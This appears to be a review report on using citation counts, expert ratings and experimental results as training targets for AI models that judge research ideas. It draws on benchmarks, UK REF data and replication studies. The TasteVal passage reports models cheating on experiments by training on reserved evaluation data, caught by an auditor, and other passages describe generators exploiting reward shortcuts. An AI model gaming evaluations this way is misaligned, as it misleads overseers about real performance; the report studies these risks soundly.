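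Their tests of language models also raise doubt about what the benchmark measures. Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored between roughly 20 and 33 out of 100 without special tools, and 47 to 52 with tools that could look up citation counts, journals and authors. Looking up a paper's citations is a good way to match the index, but it does not require judging in advance which work is worth pursuing. The models' scores on semantic novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness had almost no correlation with the index, with or without the tools.

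### Prizes, patents and code

*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps different kinds of success separate. Its benchmark contains 215,928 preference pairs from 19 fields, each labelled by one of seven outcomes. For prizes, one paper won and the other did not. For the rest, one paper has at least twice as many citations, patent references, media mentions, downloads, or GitHub stars as the other. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on all seven outcomes together. The table gives the percentage of test pairs the model got right, where guessing would score 50.

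| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| News and social media mentions | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Citations | 63.0 | 69.9 |
| Downloads of AI models | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| References in patents | 54.9 | 64.0 |
| Downloads of datasets | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| GitHub stars | 57.3 | 62.6 |

Some of these outcomes capture value that citations can miss. A company may build on a finding and cite it in a patent without publishing any research, and a programmer may use a paper's software without writing papers. Downloads and stars are imperfect signs of such use, because people also download or star things they never open. The models also judged code, datasets and AI models from the finished product's documentation, and a new idea has no such documentation.

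Prizes were the easiest outcome to predict, but they have two problems as a target. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained averaged 89.8 per cent on Nobel Prize pairs and 74.8 per cent on other awards. Nobel-winning papers are famous, so the models' original training data probably included many of them, along with praise for them. What counts as a prize also differs between fields. In computer science, the prizes are best-paper awards from major conferences, while in fifteen other fields they are paper awards from the publisher MDPI.

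A model trained on all seven outcomes together had an average accuracy of 68.5 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for models trained on one outcome each. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the outcomes provide complementary information, but the joint model was also trained on about seven times as many pairs as a typical single-outcome model. Their smaller Llama model reached only 54.2 per cent when trained on each outcome separately and 66.4 per cent when trained on them together, so a shortage of examples could explain much of the difference. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same number of pairs.

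### What combining metrics can repair

Combining measures helps most when their errors are unrelated. A paper may miss a prize because one committee had unusual preferences, and miss media coverage because it appeared on a busy news day. Averaging tends to cancel out such errors. Other errors affect many measures at once. If a famous laboratory attracts more citations, prizes and news coverage for work of the same quality, averaging the three will preserve its advantage. Zhu and colleagues warn that awards, media attention and software adoption may all favour certain fields or institutions.

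A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every metric is the sum of three parts:

metric = worth + shared bias + independent error

Suppose that worth has a variance of 1 across papers, that the two sources of error have a combined variance of 2, and that all three are uncorrelated. Any single metric then has a correlation of 0.58 with worth. If all the error is independent across metrics, averaging seven of them raises the correlation to 0.88. If half the error variance is shared, averaging seven raises it only to 0.68, and adding more metrics of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.71.

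Agreement between metrics does not show whether their errors are independent or shared. In this example, two metrics have a correlation of 0.33 when their errors are independent and 0.67 when half the error variance is shared, so they agree more in the case where averaging helps less. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which papers mentioned in patents or the media were 5 to 18 times as likely as a randomly chosen paper to become high-impact. The overlap could mean that all these outcomes reflect good work, or that well-known work attracts every kind of attention.

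Careful pairing can remove a bias that developers have identified. SciImpact takes both papers in each Nobel pair from the same scientist, so a model cannot succeed by learning which scientists win prizes. But choosing weights by how well they predict citations, as SciTaste-Bench does, can make a shared bias worse. If large teams receive more citations partly because more people know their members, that advantage increases the weight given to team size. To find weights that cancel the bias, developers would need some papers whose worth they had judged independently of fame.

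## The case for targets outside bibliometrics

### What the assessment reformers rule out

To judge a paper's worth independently of its fame, someone has to read it or test its claims. Reformers of research assessment have been asking universities and funders to do more reading since 2013, when a group of journal editors and publishers released the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Its signatories agree not to use journal-based metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", or in decisions about hiring, promotion and funding. They may still use citations to individual papers as part of "a broad range of impact measures".

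In 2015, Diana Hicks and four other specialists in research evaluation published the Leiden Manifesto, a list of ten principles, in *Nature*. The first is that "quantitative evaluation should support qualitative, expert assessment". Hicks and her colleagues accept citation statistics that allow for differences between fields, but warn that a single indicator will "invite gaming and goal displacement".

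The most recent agreement, from 2022, led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Its signatories promise to make peer review central and to abandon "inappropriate uses" of journal- and publication-based metrics, though they may still use numbers responsibly to support peer review. More than 700 organisations have signed the CoARA agreement, and DORA has more than 20,000 signatories, most of them individuals, but neither is legally binding.

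The reformers were writing about committees that judge people and papers, so their rules apply only partly to training a model. DORA's main rule counts against using journal tiers, which label an article by where it appeared, but citation counts for individual papers don't violate it. The other two agreements are harder to reconcile with citation training, because they allow numbers that inform an expert's judgment, and no expert is involved when a generator is trained only against a citation judge.

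Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, raise two objections that concern AI directly. The first is that citations and journal decisions arrive long after the choice they are supposed to grade. By then the papers may be in a model's training data, which makes a fair test hard to build. The second is that these metrics capture the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of venues and network effects more than quality. Trehan and Chopra base the second objection on a 2018 review and offer no new measurements. Some researchers who have used citation metrics also doubt them. In *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two co-authors tested models on how fast papers gather citations, but they suspect that this speed is a flawed proxy for research taste.

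### Asking experts to choose

The most direct replacement for citation metrics is to ask experienced researchers which of two proposals is better. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

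Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49 per cent. Discussion seems to have helped only where researchers said they were strongly confident. Agreement after discussion was 68 per cent on those judgments, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. They let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the labels 77 per cent of the time, and Baig and colleagues use this figure for human accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the figure measures how far researchers agree, and they could agree and still be wrong.

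Most models did no better than chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent with long reasoning and 48 per cent with brief reasoning. Models of the same generation can solve famous mathematics problems, so general ability evidently does not make a model agree with these ten researchers.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for every fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. One reader of Baig and colleagues' online summary doubted that either side had the resources for a considered opinion.

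Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of those errors. In 23 per cent they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in another 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could in principle settle the disagreements about facts, but not those about how to weigh the criteria.

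### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers value different things, a developer can train on one person's preferences instead of a common standard. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters, two PhD researchers and three language models. Each rater scored the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. Each reward model was trained on its rater's scores for 320 requests and tested on the other 80. The table gives the percentage of pairs of ideas that each reward model put in the same order as the two human raters.

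| Reward model trained on ratings by | Matches PhD 1 | Matches PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| PhD 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

The two people shared much of their taste. Accuracy fell by only about two points for PhD 1 and five for PhD 2 when each was predicted with the other's reward model. Ratings by language models were a much poorer substitute, and Haiku's were useless for predicting PhD 2. This is a reason for caution about the citation-trained generators, because the evidence that they propose better ideas comes almost entirely from language-model judges.

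Gu and colleagues then trained a small generator for each rater. Its reward was the taste score minus penalties for faults such as repackaging existing work or stating expected outcomes as established results. A separate model first rewrote every idea in neutral wording, so the generator could not raise its score with persuasive prose alone. PhD 1 preferred the trained generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older general model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, the generators' ideas would have won at least 36 of the 60 pairs about one time in thirteen. The reward models learned the two researchers' preferences well, but it is less certain that the generators learned to satisfy them.

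Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot to ask of anyone. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers for 15 comparisons each. They could manage with so few because they began with a model of the average scientist's preferences. A language model scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and the predicted preference between proposals A and B is mainly a weighted sum of the differences:

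preference for A = w₁ × (A's lead in novelty) + w₂ × (A's lead in generality) + …

A positive weighted total favors A. Suppose A leads by two points in novelty and trails by one in generality. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 gets a total of +1 and picks A, while one who gives novelty a weight of 1 and generality a weight of 3 gets −1 and picks B. The method uses the 15 comparisons to adjust the weights and can also use them to add rules for special cases. Fan and colleagues report that it captured opposite preferences over the same pairs of proposals. A citation label ranks one proposal higher for everyone, so on those pairs it must be wrong for at least one researcher.

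Their approach can use publication records. It derives the average scientist's preferences from evidence that emerged after the proposals, which can include citations, and then corrects those preferences with individual comparisons. Developers could likewise use citations as a starting point that people's own choices can override.

Instead of interviewing anyone, Trehan and Chopra collected 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine-learning papers. One option in each pair was a direction the paper's authors had recommended, and the other came from the future-work section of a similar paper. They showed each pair to eight models in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent for each. In a small pilot, ten people picked the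 authors' direction in 58 of 95 choices (61 per cent), seeing each pair only once.

Trehan and Chopra don't treat the direction chosen by a paper's authors as correct, since the alternative is also a real research plan and might be better. They use the disagreements to describe what models prefer. In one pair, a paper had shown a more efficient way to adapt language models, and its authors wanted to build it into existing systems. GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed that as engineering and picked the plan to test whether the method generalised, while Gemini 3 Pro picked the authors' plan.

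A model trained on these choices could learn a simple shortcut. The authors' direction was closer in meaning to the rest of the paper in 64 of the 80 pairs, so always picking the closer option would score 80 per cent, higher than any of the eight models, without judging the merits of either direction. None of the models seems to follow that rule now, but rewarding a model for matching the authors would encourage it.

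### Matching what a community goes on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare proposals with the work of a whole field. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, then compared these with 11,566 papers that human researchers published in the same fields between January and August 2026.

The comparison covers the ideas in each document and the earlier papers it cites. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It then checks whether any similar proposal matches a human paper under each heading. Rarer matches get more weight. If a fraction p of human papers match a similar paper under a heading, a match under that heading has weight −log₂ p, so the weight is 1 if half of human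 papers match and 3 if only an eighth do.

Human papers don't match each other closely either. In machine learning systems, they shared only 13.6 per cent of this weighted content with other 2026 papers, which Zhong and colleagues use as the human level. On average across fields, the agents reached 26 per cent of the human level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and research plans. With populations up to 17 times larger, the overlap still levelled off far below the human level.

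Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal that matches no 2026 paper may still be a good direction the field has not yet taken, so they asked experts to review proposals without knowing which were written by AI. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which suggests that a match is some evidence of quality. But the experts come from the same communities that produced the papers, so ratings and matches could both undervalue an unfamiliar idea.

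An older model also outscored a newer one, which is odd for a measure of taste. When agents in machine learning systems could read one another's proposals, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched 5.95 per cent of the human papers' weighted content. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released fifteen months later, matched 2.32 per cent. The older model could not have seen the 2026 papers, so memory does not explain its lead. A generator trained on this score would learn to propose what others were about to do anyway, which would be of little use to a funder. The target also still depends on publication records, though not on citation counts.

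### Running the experiments

All the targets so far depend on somebody's opinion of an idea, and opinions can change once people try it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model. The model's ideas had scored higher before the experiments, but their scores fell further afterwards, and the advantage disappeared. A reward based on results would account for what people learn by carrying out an idea.

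TasteVal already scores models on real experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn separate judgment from programming skill by letting the tested model only describe experiments, which a second model then codes and runs. Human experts, 24 in all, worked under the same conditions. The measure is called the compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

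A model's multiplier is the time the best expert attempt took to reach its final score, divided by the time the model took to first reach that score. If the expert attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months.

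Real results are harder to dispute than opinions, but models can still cheat to get them. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every submission and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common form of cheating was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the strongest models. A developer who used such results as rewards would need the same checks, because training would reinforce any cheating that the checks missed.

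The larger limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, all with quick, easily checked answers. An AI can be good at experiments without being good at choosing what to study. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *rTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to testing the choice of what to study, because its agents receive a published paper and decide what to test next.

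*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses experimental results to improve research ideas. The system turns a written idea into code and runs it. The researchers applied it to training a small language model faster and to improving a model's mathematical reasoning after its initial training. One method kept the best-scoring ideas and generated new ones from them. Within ten rounds, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised accuracy on the reasoning problem from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent.

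Reinforcement learning on the same kind of results did worse. It raised the average score of the generator's ideas but not that of the best ones, because the generator settled on a few simple ideas. Trehan and Chopra include a system of this kind among their test cases. More than 90 per cent of its ideas ran, but those with longer reasoning behind them ran less often. If a failed run gets no reward, the generator learns to avoid ideas that are hard to implement, including good ones.

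Trehan and Chopra also point out that rewards from execution work best once a problem has a checkable objective and a feasible way to test it. A week of computing can show that a training method is faster, but not whether faster training was the right thing to work on. For fields with slower experiments, developers could use the replication of published findings as a training target, though only for work that someone has already chosen and done.

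### Few, noisy and conservative

The table compares these targets with citations.

| Target | Main cost | Delay | Labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (Tong and colleagues) | Almost none | Months to decades | 720,341 training pairs | How often later papers cite the work |
| Expert choice (Baig and colleagues) | About 90 researcher-hours | None after rating | 92 pairs | Which proposal safety researchers prefer |
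| Individual preference (Gu and colleagues) | Rating 2,000 ideas per person | None after rating | 2,000 ratings per person | What one researcher likes |
| Authors' future work (Trehan and Chopra) | Filtering published papers | None after publication | 80 pairs | What authors say should come next |
| Later publications (Zhong and colleagues) | Collecting and comparing papers | Up to eight months | 11,566 papers | Resemblance to what a field publishes |
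| Experimental efficiency (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Up to 40 processor-hours per run | Up to five days | 8 tasks | Speed of progress on a given problem |
| Executed ideas (Si and colleagues) | Computing for every idea | Hours | One score per idea, on 2 problems | Whether an idea improves a chosen score |

Supporters of citation targets can reply that expert labels are too few to train on. By TASTE's timetable, four researchers each spent half an hour on each of 45 questions, for a total of 90 hours, or about an hour per usable pair. At that rate, labelling Tong and colleagues' training set would take one person about 350 working years. But developers may not need that many labels, because Gu and colleagues' reward models learned a person's preferences from 1,600 rated ideas.

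Larger collections of expert opinion are also possible. Bao, Wu and colleagues (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 2026) asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers, and obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Public peer reviews are another source. Ho, Liu and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. These labels measure the quality of a proposal's method separately from its popularity, which citation counts cannot do.

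Noise is a more serious problem. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61.0 per cent of the time. A simple calculation shows what that implies. Suppose every pair has a better paper and each reviewer independently identifies it with probability q. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

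q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61, which gives q ≈ 0.73

One reviewer would then be right 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 88 per cent. Averaging can therefore make expert labels fairly accurate, but it multiplies their cost by five. It also works only if reviewers' errors are independent, and they won't be if reviewers share a preference for safe work.

Bao and colleagues found that when scientists said which hypotheses they would be willing to pursue, the probability of being true mattered about two and a half times as much as novelty. The scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own work. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may explain some of that reluctance. A generator trained on their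 willingness would probably learn to propose safe extensions of existing work.

This objection applies to citations too, because the scientists who avoid risky ideas also decide what to cite. With expert ratings, a developer can at least ask about novelty, feasibility and probability separately and choose how much each should count. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on such ratings. In biology, 69 per cent of the time it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel, while general-purpose language models scored between 53 and 61 per cent on the same kinds of pairs. Bao and colleagues note that 69 per cent is higher than the 61.0 per cent agreement between reviewers, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged finished papers, while the model predicted one person's ratings of short hypotheses.

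Developers who can't afford to train on expert labels can still use them to test a model trained on citations. Baig and colleagues recommend TASTE mainly for this purpose. With only 92 pairs, though, a model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points. The test could show that training had raised a model from chance to human level, but it probably wouldn't detect a five-point improvement.

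## Do citations track the quality of research?

The less closely citations track research quality, the more a citation-trained model needs checking against experts. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, divide research quality into soundness (whether the findings hold up), originality, scientific value and societal value. They argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that no evidence links citations to the other parts of quality.

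Citations plausibly track a paper's usefulness to other researchers better than its soundness, novelty or societal value. Researchers usually cite the results they build on, but their citations reflect soundness only if they have checked those results, or have tried to use them and found that they failed. Novel work may be cited heavily or hardly at all, because a new idea may start a field or go unread for years. Citations mostly miss societal value, because a nurse who changes a treatment after reading a paper seldom publishes a paper that cites it.

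### Scores from the UK's national assessment

The best evidence on how citations compare with expert opinion comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which guides about £2 billion of UK research funding a year. Researchers submit their best recent work, and panels grade each output for originality, significance and rigour, from one star ("recognised nationally") to four ("world-leading"). In the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts graded 185,594 outputs. Two experts scored each output separately and then agreed on a score, so each expert had about 370 to read in roughly a year.

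*The Metric Tide*, an independent review from 2015, compared grades from the previous round with citations to individual outputs. The analysis covered 149,670 outputs, according to *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022). The Spearman correlation was 0.38 for work from 2008 but only 0.15 for work from 2013, which had had little time to collect citations. Correlations also varied by field. They were around 0.6 or 0.7 in clinical medicine, chemistry, physics and biology, and usually below 0.3 in the social sciences, arts and humanities.

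Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, repeated the comparison with 87,739 journal articles from 2014 to 2018. They removed duplicates, which had distorted the earlier figures because several universities can submit the same article. They also adjusted the counts for field and year:

citation score = ln(1 + citations) / average of ln(1 + citations) for the same field and year

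A score of 1 is the world average, and the logarithm keeps a few very high citation counts from dominating. The scores correlated positively with expert grades in all 34 subject areas, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with chemistry the highest. Physics, biology and medicine were also near the top, and the arts and humanities were at the bottom. Engineering and the social sciences tended to fall in between, and mathematics had a correlation of 0.35.

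Every article in this comparison had at least two years of citations, and restricting the comparison to articles with at least five years changed the results little. The earlier review's figure for 2013 was therefore probably low because the papers were barely a year old. Tong and colleagues' test on 2025 papers may have the same weakness, because its labels also rest on early citations.

Very high citation counts did not guarantee a top grade. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 most cited articles in each subject area and found no area where all 25 had four stars, though seven areas came close. They conclude that in most areas an extremely highly cited article is probably not world-leading.

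The grades are an imperfect measure of quality, and their flaws can lower or raise the correlations. Experts' errors lower them. If grades from two independent panels had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, these errors alone could have reduced a true correlation of 0.81 to the observed 0.57. The narrow range of grades also lowers the correlations, since researchers submit only their best work and 84 per cent of the articles got three or four stars. However, eleven of the panels allowed experts to consult citation data when they disagreed, which would raise the correlation. Traag (2025) calls the inability to observe quality directly the fundamental problem of research evaluation.

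The grade also combines several qualities in one number. The REF's guidance for the social sciences lists being "a primary or essential point of reference" as a mark of four-star work, which nearly describes a highly cited paper. Citations could therefore correlate with the grade because both reflect significance, even if citations were unrelated to rigour.

### Departments and single papers

Most earlier studies compared whole departments instead of individual papers, and they typically found correlations of about 0.7 between citation metrics and peer review. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) also compared departments, using the 2014 REF results. It compared each department's percentage of four-star outputs with its percentage of papers among the 10 per cent most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics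 and above 0.8 in clinical medicine, chemistry, economics and public health. If the UK had used citations instead of panels in physics, a department's share of four-star work would typically have changed by about three percentage points. Under Traag and Waltman's model of expert error, a second panel might have changed it by almost as much.

Departments agree better than papers because errors cancel when many papers go into one average. Suppose that citation scores and expert grades each equal a paper's true quality plus an independent error. For averages over n papers, the correlation between the two is:

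correlation = (D + P/n) / (D + (P + E)/n)

Suppose the quality of papers has a variance of 0.2 between departments and 0.8 within a department, and two measures of quality have independent errors, each with a variance of 2. The correlation between the two measures is 0.33 for single papers and 0.84 for department averages over 50 papers. Averaging raises the correlation without making either measure better at judging a single paper.

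As with combined metrics, averaging cannot remove a shared bias, such as a university's reputation raising both its grades and its citations. Averaging also does not always help much. In mathematics, the correlation for departments was only 0.39, close to the 0.35 that Thelwall and colleagues found for single articles in the next round.

Some studies report correlations above 0.9 because they compare a department's total citations with its total amount of highly graded work, and large departments have more of both. Traag and Waltman took two unrelated measures, multiplied each by the same simulated department sizes, and got correlations as high as 0.7 to 0.8. In mathematics, the correlation between citations and grades rose from 0.39 to 0.96 when they switched to totals.

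A training label compares two individual papers, so it contains the full error in both papers' citation counts. Training on many pairs averages out only the random part of that error. A department-level correlation of 0.86 is therefore a poor guide to label quality.

### Citations and replication

Replication, or testing the same question again with new data, checks soundness more directly than a grade does. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three large replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, whose papers from that period averaged around 40 citations a year.

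Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would hold up and predicted the results well. The papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results then attract citations. They could not test this explanation.

The press release for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted a finding as replicated if the replication was statistically significant in the same direction. In *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog discussion named after the paper, Carol Ting objected to treating every finding that failed this test as false. When they used the size of the replicated effect instead of this yes-or-no test, the link with citations was weaker and only marginally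 significant. A commenter on the blog worried about selection, since a team that picks famous papers it already doubts will find that famous papers fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose their three projects because each selected papers by objective criteria, which partly answers this worry.

A larger sample did not confirm that unsound papers attract more citations. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Citations did not predict success, and the data favoured no relationship over some relationship by 13 to 1. For psychology, the safer conclusion is that citation counts give almost no information about whether a result will replicate.

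Dougherty and Horne also used software to recalculate the statistics in 45,144 articles from psychology and neuroscience. About one article in eight had an error that changed whether a result was significant. Those articles had slightly more citations on average than the others (52 against 47), but citations no longer predicted errors after controlling for the area of psychology, the year and the number of tests. Highly cited papers did not report meaningfully stronger statistical evidence either.

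Journal prestige, the label that Gong and colleagues prefer, tracked quality a little better on one measure. Such errors fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 in those with the highest. But articles in high-impact journals reported slightly weaker evidence, and their findings seemed less likely to replicate, though the replication data were inconclusive.

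The most recent results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 journals and succeeded for 49.3 per cent. They did not examine what predicts success. In a companion study, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2025), Abatayo and colleagues correlated how well findings held up with other possible signs of credibility, and the median strength of the correlation was 0.08. An easily obtained indicator is therefore unlikely to be a good proxy for soundness.

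Human forecasters did much better. Two groups predicted SCORE's replications with 76 and 78 per cent accuracy, while none of three automated systems predicted them consistently, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Readers can evidently spot signs that a study is unsound before anyone repeats it. Citation counts in psychology don't reflect that information, perhaps because authors may find a claim worth discussing without being confident that it is true.

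The relationship may be different where other researchers need a result to work before they can use it. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compared reproducible and non-reproducible computational models. Among models from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones had about 30 per cent more citations. The advantage was much less certain when the comparison included models from 2010 to 2012. A model that runs is easier to build on, so in this case the sounder work is also more useful.

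### Citations after a refutation

If scientists stopped citing refuted papers, citation counts would eventually reflect the refutations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after the failed replications appeared, and only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) did find a decline when it compared citations to 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. Yearly citations averaged about 21 after the failure, 14 per cent below the roughly 24 implied by the earlier trend. The decline grew with time, but other criticism of the same work could have caused part of it.

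A drop of that size would hardly affect a training label, because citations accumulate. A paper might get 24 citations a year for ten years, then fail to replicate and get 14 per cent fewer a year for the next five. It would end with about 343 citations instead of 360, a loss of less than 5 per cent. Tong and colleagues require the citation counts of the papers in a pair to differ by at least 30 per cent, so a loss this small would rarely reverse a label.

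Retraction has a clearer effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite earlier evidence that papers attract significantly fewer citations after they are retracted, though they keep those they already have. Some discredited papers are also cited because they are notorious. Thelwall and colleagues give the examples of the article that linked the MMR vaccine to autism and the original report of cold fusion.

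Developers can remove retracted papers from their training data, since journals announce retractions, but they can't remove most unsound findings, because nobody has tested them again. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 studies, and only 24 of them had a replication that met its criteria.

Refuted work may continue to be cited partly because many citations involve little reliance on the cited paper, as the 2020 survey of authors found. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. An author who needs a supporting reference for an introduction has little reason to look for failed replications of it.

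### What the correlations mean for training labels

A correlation can be turned into the accuracy of a label. If citation scores and expert opinion both follow bell curves, and ρ is their Spearman correlation, the more cited of two randomly chosen papers is also the one experts prefer with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

The table applies this to Thelwall and colleagues' figures. The last column covers pairs whose citation scores differ by two standard deviations, since developers usually leave out pairs with similar scores.

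| Subject area | Correlation with expert grades | Label correct, random pair | Label correct, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 70% | 85% |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 62% | 71% |
| Weakest area | 0.02 | 51% | 51% |

Physics, biology and medicine belong nearer the top of this table than the bottom. Tong and colleagues draw their training pairs mostly from physics and exclude pairs with small citation gaps, so most of their labels should agree with physicists' judgements of significance. If the remaining errors are mostly random, the trained model could agree with experts more often than its labels do. It is less clear whether the model also learns to recognise sound work, since the REF grades don't measure rigour separately.

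In mathematics, nearly three labels in ten would be wrong even with a wide citation gap. If a developer trains one model on all fields, a mathematics pair will by default influence the model as much as a physics pair, although its label is less reliable. The developer could give mathematics pairs less weight or ask mathematicians to check a sample.

Citations agree with expert judgment less well in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. Judging by the replication results, a model trained on psychology citations would also learn something about which findings psychologists discuss but almost nothing about which ones are true. More citation pairs would not fix this. The developer would need labels for soundness, such as replication results or forecasts from people who are good at predicting them.

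In the humanities fields where citation labels are weakest, they are barely more accurate than chance. Learning from them would take hundreds of times as many pairs of papers as in chemistry, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the labels' margin over chance. Even with that many pairs, a slight tendency to cite some topics more than others would outweigh the quality signal.

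## Does comparing papers within a field remove the bias?

Papers on some topics collect far more citations than equally good papers on others. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* gives an average of 2.4 citations per paper in mathematics and 20.4 in molecular biology and genetics. A developer who made preference pairs from raw counts across all of science would partly be teaching a model to prefer biology to mathematics. The usual remedy is field normalisation, which adjusts a paper's citation count for what is typical in its field and year. Pairing papers from the same field, as Tong and colleagues do, serves the same purpose. Either method requires deciding where one field ends and the next begins, and that decision can reverse a label.

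### Why fields differ

Every citation a paper receives is an entry in another paper's reference list, so papers in fields with long reference lists tend to receive more citations. Growth adds to the difference. Suppose each paper in a field cites R earlier papers from the same field, all of them L years old, and the field's yearly output grows at a rate g. The average paper then ends up with:

average citations = R × (1 + g)^L

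If each paper cites 20 others and the field does not grow, papers receive an average of 20 citations. If the field grows by 10 per cent a year and the references are five years old, the average rises to 32 even though the papers are no better, because the field is publishing 1.6 times as many papers by the time it cites them.

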